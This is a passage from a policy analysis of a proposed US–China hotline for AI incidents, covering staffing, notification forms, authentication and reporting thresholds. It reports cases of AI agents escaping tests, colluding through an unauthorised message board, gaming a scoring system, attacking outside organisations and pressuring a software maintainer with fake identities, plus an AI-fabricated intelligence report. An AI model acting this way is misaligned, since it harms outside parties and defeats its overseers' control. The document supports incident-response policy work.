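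On the same days, officers from both countries were in Shanghai for their yearly talks on safety at sea and in the air, which China had suspended in 2022. They reviewed how well each side had followed the rules for encounters between ships and aircraft, and discussed topics for 2027, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026).

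The friendly meetings in 2026 are welcome, but they are weaker evidence about the next crisis than they might seem. Freeman and McFarland describe a cycle in which China suspends military contacts during a crisis and negotiates new ones afterwards. The presidents' line came out of talks that followed a confrontation over Taiwan in 1996. A year of friendly meetings fits this cycle, so it doesn't show whether China has changed. Only a call during a serious dispute could show that, and none has been publicly reported since the balloon incident.

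### How far the record applies to an AI accident

Most of the cases above involve ships, aircraft or Taiwan, and Beijing thinks the Americans should not have been there in the first place. If an AI agent escaped from a test at an American company and entered Chinese networks, China would have a grievance, but the company would not have been asserting a right to enter them. Nor would warning China make it easier to do so again. The seatbelt objection is therefore weaker here, but it still has some force. Bessent calls his policy "safe acceleration", and a Chinese official could reasonably reply that Washington wants the hotline so that it can keep developing AI quickly.

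Chinese participants in the crisis simulations set what may be a helpful precedent by distinguishing humanitarian help from matters of sovereignty. For instance, they would let foreigners search for missing people in waters China claims, but not recover the aircraft. A message about a hospital system that an agent has disabled could count as humanitarian, but a request to send American engineers into a Chinese data centre almost certainly would not.

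A notification also requires less of the other side than a telephone call. Austin needed Wei to come to the phone, but a written list of the addresses an agent is using can help Chinese technicians even if no minister ever replies. The list must still reach those technicians. If it sits unread while leaders settle on a position, it is no more useful than an unanswered call, and it is still unclear who would be allowed to open it.

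Delay is the biggest problem that carries over from the earlier hotlines. In the invented case of the Ohio hospitals, the American president approved retaliation in the twelfth hour. A 12-hour silence like the one in 2001 would have used up all the available time, and a 24-hour wait like the one in 2009 would have been too long. The earlier estimate that a warning would succeed about one time in three was based on an 80 per cent chance of an answer. If the chance of an answer in time were 20 per cent and the other four conditions stayed the same, a warning would succeed about one time in twelve.

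Twenty per cent is probably too pessimistic for an accident in quiet times and about right for one during a dispute over Taiwan. The two governments could treat the incident channel as technical and keep it separate from their disputes, but a similar earlier effort is discouraging. In May 2014, after Washington indicted Chinese hackers with alleged links to the military, China suspended its part in a joint working group on cybersecurity. Beijing did so in protest, even though the subject was fairly civilian and the group was useful to both sides. An American indictment over copied AI models could lead China to suspend the new channel too.

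There is almost no record of calls from Beijing to Washington. In all seven cases Washington was trying to reach Beijing. If an AI agent escaped from a Chinese lab, Beijing would have to call first, and its reluctance to answer calls is only indirect evidence of whether it would. The habits behind that reluctance would still be an obstacle, because an official would have to report bad news to his superiors, and they would have to agree on who was to blame before anyone could tell the Americans. But Beijing would at least be choosing to call, and in 2020 fear of an American attack was enough to make it want to talk.

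## Who would answer a call about AI

Neither government has named anyone to take a call about an AI accident. In 2023, by contrast, the Pentagon knew whom to call, although China's defence minister refused to take the call. In the headline of *Beijing and Washington agree to talk about an AI hotline*, a Fortune newsletter published two days after Bessent's announcement, Kahn (2026) asked who would answer the call.

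Kahn describes two incidents that would need very different people on the line. In the first, which nearly happened earlier in 2026 according to a CNN report that Kahn cites, an AI-generated intelligence report suggested that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. The AI model had made this up, and the error was discovered only after aircraft with armed personnel had taken off to intercept the ship. In the second, which is hypothetical, an AI system hacks banks around the world and copies itself onto servers in many countries. Kahn doubts that a hotline would do much to contain such an incident, because stopping it might mean shutting down large parts of the internet, but grants that a warning could help the other country protect its financial system.

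If the Americans had boarded the ship, Washington would have needed a Chinese officer who could keep nearby forces from reacting. That officer could do little about the banks, so a warning about them should go to engineers who can block the program's traffic and regulators who can get banks to disconnect. The official texts don't help in either case because they don't name an agency or specify even the hours or the language.

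### The candidates

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps companies and public services defend their networks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests AI models.

| Office | What it would bring | What it lacks | Open at night? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Treasury | Leads the AI talks; ties to banks | AI engineers | No known desk for foreign governments |
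| White House | Authority over the other agencies | Technical staff | Yes, the Situation Room |
| State Department | Diplomats who deal with Beijing; a centre for written notifications | AI engineers | Yes |
| Pentagon | Control of military forces; an existing line to Beijing | A civilian image | Yes |
| CISA | Contacts at hospitals, ports and power companies | About a third of its staff, who left in 2025 | Yes |
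| CAISI | People who test frontier models | Power to give orders | No known night watch |
| He Lifeng's office and China's commerce ministry | Lead the AI talks; access to Xi | AI engineers | No known crisis desk |
| Chinese foreign ministry | Practice in dealing with Washington | Power over technical agencies | Duty officers |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Incident reports from companies; an emergency response team | Practice in dealing with Washington | Yes |
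| Chinese industry ministry | Authority over telephone and internet companies | A known role in the talks | Duty officers |
| Chinese military | Cyber forces; the Defense Telephone Link | Freedom to answer quickly | Yes |

CAISI probably knows the American models best. Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate early versions of their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. On 2 June Trump ordered a voluntary framework for the government's dealings with developers of the most advanced models. The order calls for a month of access before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The government had still not published the framework on 9 September, when ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH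 AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to release it.

Even a month's access may come too late. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI's agent got into the Australian government portal during an internal training and evaluation exercise. A model can therefore escape before any government tester has seen it, and CAISI's staff would have to ask the company about it.

The same June order created what may be the most useful American team. Trump told the Treasury, CISA and the National Security Agency to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", which would work with companies to find and fix security holes in software, according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster. The clearinghouse connects the Treasury, which leads the talks, with two agencies that understand networks. But the NSA also spies on China, so a Chinese official would hesitate to describe an unfixed hole to a group that includes it.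 American officials have a similar reason to be careful with China's industry ministry, because Chinese rules in force since 2021 require companies to report such holes to the ministry within 48 hours.

The White House also has an AI task force, and Trump said on 19 September that he would create an "AI Force" under an AI czar. Either might set policy for the channel, but neither is known to have staff on duty overnight.

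In China, the Cyberspace Administration looks like the best technical choice. Its emergency response team, CNCERT, already receives reports of cyber incidents and passes on warnings. But the Cyberspace Administration is also China's internet censor, so a message about an escaped agent might reach officials who think first about what the public will hear. China's AI safety institute, which Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) studied for the Carnegie Endowment, is a network of existing research bodies. It could supply experts but could not order a company to shut down a system.

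China's foreign ministry has the least experience with software, though it has dealt with Americans the most. According to TokenFeed's *Two superpowers agree to talk about the thing neither can control*, Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, thinks Beijing limited the earlier AI talks by sending that ministry instead of a technical agency. TokenFeed is a second-hand source, but the complaint is plausible. If an American diplomat asks whether an AI agent can copy itself and the Chinese diplomat has to check with someone else, the conversation will be slow even if both want it to succeed.

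### A line negotiated by finance and trade officials

The channel came out of the trade talks in New York. Li Chenggang, China's chief trade negotiator, sat beside He Lifeng, according to Dominican Republic Post's *What’s the US–China AI ‘hotline’ that Trump plans to pitch to Xi* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera article. So the agreement's negotiators would not normally help deal with a computer intrusion.

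He Lifeng sits on the Politburo, the party's inner leadership, and can probably get a message to Xi faster than most ministers could. Bessent can do the same with Trump. This access matters a lot because so few people in the Chinese government are allowed to approve a reply to Washington. The Treasury would also be a sensible place to send a warning about banks, but a much worse one for a list of compromised accounts at a hospital. Banks were already making urgent repairs in May after Anthropic's Mythos model exposed serious security holes, The Daily Signal reported.

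A bigger problem is that Bessent and He also bargain over tariffs. Suppose a Chinese lab's agent escapes two days before a tariff deadline. The staff working for He would have to decide whether to tell their opponents embarrassing news about Chinese technology, and Bessent's staff might wonder why they were hearing it that week. A column in Jewish World Review argued before the summit that the AI talks had to be kept separate from the economic contest, so that neither side could use the most serious risks as bargaining chips.

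The two governments could largely achieve this by separating the talks from the hotline. Bessent and He would keep the AI Dialogue, where their rank is useful, and offices with no role in trade would run the hotline. Those offices would also remain after both men left their jobs.

### From an engineer to a foreign government

In the invented case of the Ohio hospitals, about an hour passed between the Hangzhou company's call to a regulator and Beijing's notification to Washington. That was generous. Imagine the reverse, in which an American company's agent gets into the network of a Chinese port. The warning has to change hands seven times:

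1. An engineer sees strange addresses in the agent's logs and tells the company's security team. They may be a logging error, and nobody likes waking a manager over one of those.
2. The security team tells the executives and lawyers. The lawyers may want to wait, because a written admission could become evidence in court.
3. The company tells the federal government, once it has worked out which part. CAISI may know the model, CISA deals with cyber incidents, and the FBI investigates break-ins.
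4. That agency tells the White House. Intelligence officials will want to check that American spies are not in the same network, since a list of compromised accounts could expose them.
5. The White House approves a notification, and the American desk sends it to the Chinese one.
6. The Chinese desk passes it to CNCERT. A cautious duty officer may send it up to the leadership instead and wait.
7. CNCERT tells the port, where someone must decide whether to stop the cranes.

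If each handover took two hours, the warning would reach the port after 14 hours. In the Ohio case, the American president approved retaliation in the twelfth hour. Most of the delay would come before the message left the United States, so a Chinese official who answered immediately would shorten only part of the delay.

At the third handover, a company whose agent has broken into a foreign port might reasonably fear that it is reporting itself to a prosecutor. Trump says that the Justice Department is America's guardrail on AI, and Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) notes that the June order made enforcement against AI-enabled cybercrime a priority. Aviation has a partial answer. American pilots who promptly report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, provided the mistake was neither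 deliberate nor criminal. AI companies could get similar protection for a report made within, say, three hours.

The Australian case shows how long the first few steps can take. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the agent entered the portal in June, but Australia's government was not told until September. Australia is a close American ally and the direct effects were minor, so hostility and panic don't explain the three-month delay. A hotline between governments would not have shortened it.

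### What companies have agreed to build

On 29 September, three days after China published its text on the channel, Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists six companies that signed it: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The commitments are voluntary and cover internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the message to the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

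The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) adds that they must also form internal safety teams by the end of the year.

These promises could improve the first two handovers. With a safety team, the engineer has someone to call, and control standards could set a time limit for telling the executives. Auditors could test the arrangement by simulating an escape at 3 a.m. and timing how long the company took to reach a federal official. But these accounts of the Accord describe only teams, audits and board reviews, not a duty to warn the government within hours. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop advanced models, did not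 sign.

The companies' own policies were vague on this when the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) compared them in November 2025. One company described on-call rotations and rules for escalating an incident. The institute found no framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind, which said only that it would "aim to share" information with the authorities if a model reached a dangerous level of capability and posed a serious public risk. A relatively weak escaped agent might never meet that condition.

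The US government has not made reporting easy either. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, defines incident reporting as formal notification to a designated government body. The government has not publicly designated one for cases where an American AI agent is loose in a Chinese network. California's frontier model law requires some reports, but they go to the state's emergency office.

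Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the Accord binding. In October Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a plan that combines enforceable safety standards, reporting of serious failures and a secure line to Beijing (IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026)). The combination makes sense because Washington can tell Beijing only what companies have told it.

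On paper, Chinese companies have clearer instructions. National rules in force since November 2025 require most network operators to report serious cyber incidents to the authorities within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure to do so within one. China's cybersecurity standards body has also issued emergency guidelines for generative AI services, which sort incidents into ten categories, including data leaks and cyberattacks, and rank their severity (MLex (2025)).

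It is less clear that these rules would cover an AI agent that left a Chinese lab and did all its damage in the United States. The severity ranking depends on the importance of the services and data affected, business losses and harm to society, and a local official could easily take "society" to mean only Chinese society. If the company did report the incident, it would report to the Cyberspace Administration or the police, but the commerce ministry has been handling the talks with Washington. Information therefore probably passes more reliably from company to state in China than in America, but less reliably from the technical agency to the people allowed to talk to foreigners.

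### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

Washington and Moscow solved a similar problem in September 1987 by agreeing to open a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in each capital. The centres began work the following spring, mainly to exchange routine notifications, such as advance notice of missile launches, and later the data that arms treaties required. They were meant to supplement the leaders' hotline, which remained the channel for crises.

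The centres were dependable because they had staff on duty day and night, sent messages in writing, had people who could translate immediately, and tested the links regularly. Messages on treaty business used numbered formats with a fixed place for each fact, so that details such as a date or a missile type would not be overlooked. The 1987 agreement also required representatives of the two centres to meet at least once a year to discuss how the system was working.

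The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the defence ministry. This is encouraging for the AI channel, because Washington and Beijing don't have to find matching agencies either. The State Department could receive messages from the Cyberspace Administration, as long as each desk could reach the right people in its own government.

Under New START, the nuclear arms treaty that took effect in 2011, the United States and Russia exchanged more than 25,000 notifications. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep giving notice of long-range missile launches under an older agreement, so it evidently thought some of this routine was worth keeping even when relations were very poor.

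In 2013 Washington and Moscow agreed to use the centres for serious cyber incidents as well, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used them to warn Moscow about interference in the US election. The message got through, but Moscow kept denying that it had interfered.

This centre seems a better choice than the Treasury for the American end of the AI channel. It is already open at night, and its staff know how to handle a formal notification. It would need AI engineers on call and someone who reads Chinese on every shift. Building on one of the existing hotlines instead, as Ruhl suggested in Lawfare, might save time, but it would require dropping the procedure for arranging calls.

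### What an AI desk would need

The desk in each capital would need to be open at all times because ordinary office hours in Washington and Beijing don't overlap. In winter, Beijing is 13 hours ahead, so nine to five in Washington is 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. in Beijing. If both desks kept office hours, a message sent from Washington at 9 a.m. on a Friday would wait 59 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday in Beijing.

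Staffing the hotline around the clock would take a fairly small team. A week has 168 hours, so filling one post takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about 5.5 allowing for holidays and training. Two posts, one for a duty officer and one for a technical specialist, would take about eleven people on each side.

Good specialists will be hard to find. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* notes that both governments are still recruiting people who understand these risks, and recommends bringing in outside experts. Godek and Elmgren would include company representatives, technical officials and cybersecurity staff in the subgroups of their proposed standing body. Staff could also come from the planned exchange of testing methods described in EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). The engineers who compare tests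 when there is no incident would be good people to put on call, since they would already know what their counterparts understand.

The duty officer needs permission to send a short alert without waiting for the White House or the Politburo. The officer could report that an AI agent from one country may be in the other's networks and that details will follow. This would admit very little and could save several hours. Leaders would still have to approve any statement about causes or blame.

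The details could follow on a fixed form. In the Ohio case, Beijing's might have looked like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type | Real incident, not a test |
| Time sent | 18:40 Beijing, 05:40 Washington |
| What happened | AI agent left a company's test network |
| Still running? | Original stopped at 17:20 Beijing time; copies unknown |
| Networks affected | Hospital group in Ohio; others unknown |
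| Technical data | List of addresses used and accounts changed |
| Action requested | Reset the listed accounts |
| Next message | Within 60 minutes |

Officials must be able to answer "unknown", or they will delay sending the form until they can fill in every box. The form also reduces mistakes in translation. If an American official writes that an agent is "contained", a translator has to guess whether it is locked in one network or has only stopped doing damage. The question "Still running?" is less ambiguous. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of Brookings said that cooperation might start with limited technical information that gives away nothing sensitive. Most of the answers on this form would be information of that kind.

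Officials must also be able to tell who sent the message. During the Mumbai attacks of November 2008, a hoax caller posing as India's foreign minister threatened Pakistan's president, and Pakistan put its air force on alert. AI has made such tricks much easier, so a familiar voice or fluent official Chinese is no longer good evidence of who sent a message. In 2025 someone used AI to imitate Marco Rubio's voice and writing style in messages to three foreign ministers.

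A digital signature would catch most fake messages. The American desk would keep a secret key on an offline device, which would combine the key with the text of each message to produce a code. The Chinese desk would hold a matching public key, which can check the code but can't create one. If anyone changed even one account number on the way, the check would fail. Officials should hand over the public keys in person. Washington and Moscow did much the same in 1963, when each delivered coding tapes for its messages through its embassy in the other's capital.

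A signature proves only that the device signed the message. Someone could steal the device, bribe an officer or break into the officer's computer. Two officers should therefore approve each message, and the receiving desk should confirm any risky request by a second route. The most dangerous fake would probably be an all-clear, in which an attacker tells hospitals that the agent is gone and they can reconnect their machines. The second route could be CATALINK, a crisis communications system that Kelly and colleagues' institute aims to build to survive severe disruption.

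The staff would also have to practise. If the channel carried two real notifications a year and each officer worked a fifth of the shifts, an officer would handle one about every two and a half years, and few people do a difficult job well when they do it that rarely. Operators of the Moscow–Washington line test it every hour, and an AI desk could do the same with a short signed message. Once a month, it could also run an unannounced full drill at an awkward hour, starting with an engineer at one of the companies and ending with a technician in the other country resetting a dummy account.

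## What would count as an incident worth a call

Even with a secure line and a good form, a duty officer needs to know how serious an incident must be before it calls for a notification. If this threshold is too low, the officers at the other end receive so many messages about harmless accidents that they stop reading them closely. If it is too high, the message arrives after the damage is done, or after the other government has decided that it is under attack.

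Suppose that 500 times a year an AI agent in one of the two countries does something its operator did not authorise, and that two of those cases need the other government to act within hours. These numbers are invented. If officials report everything, the desks exchange about ten messages a week, and one in 250 is urgent. If they report only confirmed deaths, messages are rare and nobody ignores them. But in the invented case of the Ohio hospitals, the patient died in the ninth hour and the president approved retaliation in the twelfth, so a warning sent after the death would have left only about three hours to check it.

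An estimate of hundreds of cases a year has some basis. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, documented dozens of such incidents across all the major AI companies in a single report, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### The official words

Neither government has published a threshold. Bessent's two descriptions, incidents that affect national security and "serious incidents", cover different cases. If a faulty AI model gave wrong doses to patients in several hospitals and 40 died, the incident would be serious but would hardly threaten national security. An escaped agent that read a defence contractor's email and changed nothing would concern national security without doing visible harm. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, used a still broader phrase in September, saying the "key thing"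 was "avoiding shared risks", according to Dominican Republic Post.

Bessent also spoke of incidents involving either side's own models, but it isn't obvious which models those are. For example, a Chinese company may have trained a model that an American university runs on a server in Ireland. If an agent built on that model escapes, each government could reasonably expect the other to report it.

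According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that Washington and Beijing have not agreed which incidents to report or what each should do after receiving a report, so one of them could mistake a technical problem for an attack.

LaRoche is right, as far as the public texts show, that the agreement lacks criteria for a call. The channel is voluntary, so a willing government could call without them, but their absence does more harm when nobody calls. If Beijing learned from a newspaper that an American agent had spent a week in a Chinese network, it could not tell whether Washington had hidden the incident or thought it too small to mention. The lack of an agreed response is a separate problem. American officials might send a list of addresses as practical help, but Chinese officials might treat it as an admission of guilt and start preparing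 a claim for damages.

Washington and Moscow had an easier task with their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, Al-Sayed (2026) points out that the centers' messages concern a government's own actions under arms control agreements, so the sender already has and understands the information. The treaties also list the events that require a message, so an officer who learns that a missile of a listed type has moved to another base does not have to judge whether the move was serious. With frontier models, the companies have the information, and Al-Sayed notes that some of this year's break-ins came to light only because companies reported them.

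Elmgren and Koh offer the most usable definition so far. They would count a single event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is tampered with or misused, if the event endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response. They leave out slow problems, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance. The definition fits the Ohio case well. It would also keep calls fairly rare, because very few of the accidents that AI companies have disclosed needed a large-scale response.

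### Reporting laws in Europe, California and China

Legislators have already had to decide which incidents companies must report, and the two governments could borrow from their work.

| Rule | What calls for a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; violation of fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" for the most powerful models; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
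| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from a stolen or tampered-with frontier model, or from loss of control of one; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| China's cybersecurity incident rules | Incidents above a set size, such as a leak of more than 1 million people's data or direct losses of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000) | 1 to 4 hours for most operators |

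The European and Californian deadlines suit a regulator, who wants to learn from an accident, but they are far too slow for a warning. The crisis in the Ohio case was over in 20 hours. The voluntary EU code, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, allows two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies its own weights (the numbers that make it work) to an outside computer.

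California's definition also leaves a large gap, because loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. If an agent escaped from a lab in San Francisco and shut down a Chinese port without hurting anyone, the company might have nothing to report under that heading. The heading on catastrophic risk could still apply, but only if the damage exceeded a billion dollars, since the other threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

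The Chinese deadlines are closest to what a warning line needs. The rules cover attacks, technical faults and human mistakes, so a company can report a problem before it knows the cause. Their main weakness for this purpose is that they may not cover damage abroad.

According to Elmgren and Koh, China's 2025 national emergency response plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, and Xi has singled out "technological loss of control" as a concern. Beijing would therefore probably accept loss of control as a reportable incident, even if it had its own views on what else should count.

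### The rule that followed Chernobyl

The best model for a rule between governments is probably the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. A reactor at Chernobyl, in Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not announce the accident until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation. Governments adopted the convention that September, and the United States and China later joined it.

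A state must notify other countries when an accident at one of its nuclear facilities has released radioactive material, or is likely to. The material must also have crossed a border, or be able to cross one, in a way that could affect another country's radiological safety. The state must tell the countries that may be affected "forthwith", either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The first message gives the time of the accident, its nature and, where appropriate, its exact location.

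The state then has to send whatever it knows of the following:

- which facility or activity was involved
- the established or assumed cause, and how the accident is likely to develop
- what was released, how much, and in what form
- the weather and water conditions that will carry it, now and in the forecast
- measurements from the surrounding area
- what the state has done or plans to do to protect people outside the site
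- how the release will probably behave over time

It must also send updates as the situation changes and answer reasonable requests for more information.

Most of this list has an equivalent for AI. A notification could name the company and the test, describe what the agent can do, and list the networks it can reach and the steps the company has taken to stop it. The hardest item to replace is the weather forecast, which is used to predict where a cloud will drift. An agent can change its plans, so engineers may have no idea where it will go next.

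The convention's trigger is more useful than the list because it depends on what may happen to the other country. A possible release is enough, so nobody has to prove who was at fault or wait for a casualty. The convention calls for a message while the neighbours still have time to keep children indoors.

But the convention sets no numerical threshold for "radiological safety significance", so each state judges for itself. It also covers nuclear weapons accidents only if a state chooses to report them, although all five original nuclear powers, including the United States and China, have said they would. An AI agreement could similarly require states to report civilian accidents and rely on them to promise to report military ones.

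Since 1990, nuclear officials have rated the severity of accidents on an international scale that runs up to 7, the level they gave Chernobyl. The US and China have no common scale for AI incidents. Elmgren and Koh suggest starting from existing work, such as the common reporting framework of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

### Two accidents in July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face began during a test of hacking skills at OpenAI. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk, spent six days at the company investigating what its agents had done. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board, according to METR's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*. The 700 or so that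 attacked Hugging Face came from this group.

The agents were trying to do well in the test, and nobody had asked them to attack a real company. Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours they had found a way of cheating that worked across the whole test. They then spent days trying together to make the scoring system accept their cheating. The investigators focused on 7 to 13 July.

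Later that month the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also had an accident. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security staff noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems on 28 July, during a routine test. Some of the agents had been acting against real people and organisations. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that the agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, which is software that anyone may read and help to write. They also created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code.

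AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off misuse filters. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* that AISI reviewed 122 runs across seven models. The most serious attempt came from Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. In October AISI published an analysis of why the model had pursued the attack.

Neither accident is known to have reached a Chinese network. They are still good tests of a threshold for using the hotline, because both involved American frontier models that attacked outsiders without being told to, which is close to what Bessent says worries him.

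### Four ways to draw the line

Washington and Beijing could base the threshold for a call on serious harm, an AI system crossing from one country into the other, the loss of human control, or the risk that the other government takes the event for an attack. The table applies each test to the two July accidents, the false AI-generated report from the spring about a Chinese ship, and the invented Ohio case.

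| Case | Serious harm? | Crossed into the other country? | Beyond human control? | Could pass for an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | A serious breach, but no known injuries | Not as far as is known | Yes | Yes, until someone traced the source |
| UK test | None known | Not as far as is known | Yes, on a loose definition | Yes |
| Chinese ship | No, because officials found the error in time | No AI system did, but US forces nearly boarded the ship | No | Yes, if the boarding had gone ahead |
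| Ohio hospitals (invented) | Yes, with a death in hour 9 | Yes, and the company could have known by hour 3 | Yes, and the company knew by hour 2 | Yes, by hour 4, but only Washington knew |

A threshold based on death or injury would have produced no calls about the three real cases. That is reasonable for the July accidents, since there was nothing for China to do. But in the Ohio case it allows the latest call of the four, seven hours after the engineer in Hangzhou first saw that something was wrong.

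Loss of control gives the earliest warning, but officials would have to agree on what it means. AISI said harm could come from agents that "take unintended action beyond their authorized scope", according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). Both July accidents meet that definition, as do many of the dozens that METR documented. Reports of most of these would be of no use to a duty officer in Beijing. A stricter definition would cover only agents that their operators cannot stop. That might exclude AISI's agents, since they were running on the institute's own systems.

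The ship case is the best argument against relying on loss of control as the test for a call, because no agent had escaped. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a language model to write the false report, and people passed it on. Lillis and Cohen write in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026) that it circulated across the US military during the war with Iran.

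Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complains that the technology industry is too absorbed by rogue AI to pay much attention to this case, in which people were supervising the model directly. The complaint is fair when applied to thresholds, because this case came closest of the three real ones to a clash between the two countries, and a rule about runaway agents would not have covered it.

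Requiring an AI system to cross a border would exclude most incidents that don't merit a call, since a company's internal accidents would no longer count. But it is often unclear where the border is on the internet. Chinese developers publish many of their models on Hugging Face. If the agents had altered one of those models, the damage could have spread to users in China without any agent entering a Chinese network. In the UK case, the agents were American products in a British test, and they attacked a project whose users could be anywhere.

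The risk that an incident will be mistaken for an attack matters most when leaders have little time to decide. Three days before Bessent made his proposal, American and Chinese experts warned that an AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network could leave leaders only minutes to judge whether the other government had attacked. Their dialogue helps inform the official one, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Al-Sayed explains that a mistake could be so dangerous because military and nuclear command systems are entangled. The 2022 US nuclear policy review also suggests that Washington might use nuclear weapons in response to some very damaging non-nuclear attacks, possibly including cyberattacks.

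The 1971 US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents is also a precedent for this kind of threshold. The two countries promised to notify each other of unexplained incidents involving a possible nuclear detonation, and of signs of interference with their missile warning systems, if these could create a risk of nuclear war.

Its weakness is that the sender must guess what the other side will think. The engineer in Hangzhou had no way of knowing that the agent's methods resembled those of a state hacking group. The UK accident looks harmless in the table's first column, but people in the software industry would have recognised the pattern. In 2024 someone using a false identity planted malicious code in XZ Utils, a tool found on many Linux computers, after spending about two years gaining the maintainer's trust. Nobody has publicly established who was responsible, but many researchers suspect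 a state.

The two governments could reduce the guessing by agreeing on a list of networks that neither would expect the other's AI to enter by accident, such as nuclear command, power, water, hospitals, banks and telephone systems. Finding one country's AI in any of these networks would call for an immediate message, whatever it had done there. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* reports that the experts similarly proposed putting nuclear systems, the most dangerous item on the list, off limits to AI. They also proposed keeping humans in control of consequential cyberattacks and setting up a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI.

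A workable rule would probably combine several of the tests. An official would call at once if an AI system's actions or errors had affected the other country or its forces, or might soon, and that country could take them for an attack or had to act quickly to limit the harm. Under this rule, Beijing would have sent its message about the Ohio hospitals in the second or third hour. Washington would have had to call about the ship if the Chinese were likely to notice the approaching aircraft, but not if it had found the error before any aircraft took off.

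The July accidents would not have justified an urgent call to Beijing, but they would have belonged in a monthly list of lesser incidents. With the invented numbers from earlier, each desk would get twelve lists a year and perhaps one urgent call. Elmgren and Koh propose three tiers of use instead of two. The routine messages would also help keep the line in regular use, which is one of their aims.

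### Stolen models and criminal use

The theft of a frontier model might not meet any of these tests. On the day criminals copy the weights, nobody has been harmed, the files may not have left the country, the model is still under human control, and nothing looks like an attack on the other government. Yet a warning would be most useful that day, because banks and hospitals in both countries could prepare before anyone used the model against them.

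Elmgren and Koh include theft by third parties and misuse by non-state groups in their scope. Officials on both sides have shown some interest. Elmgren and Koh recall that Bessent said in May the two countries would discuss a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. More recently, EconoTimes reported that China's commerce and science ministries had proposed adding 23 AI technologies to their export control list, citing the risk that AI could escape control or spread improperly. The simplest solution is to name the theft of a frontier model as a reportable incident, with no need to show harm.

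Criminal *use* of a model needs a higher threshold, because it is already common. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. Police forces have their own ways of sharing such cases, and including them all would soon overload a crisis line. The combined rule would admit only cases that could be mistaken for a state attack or that needed an urgent response abroad, such as an AI-run attack on the payment systems of several Chinese banks from servers in Virginia.

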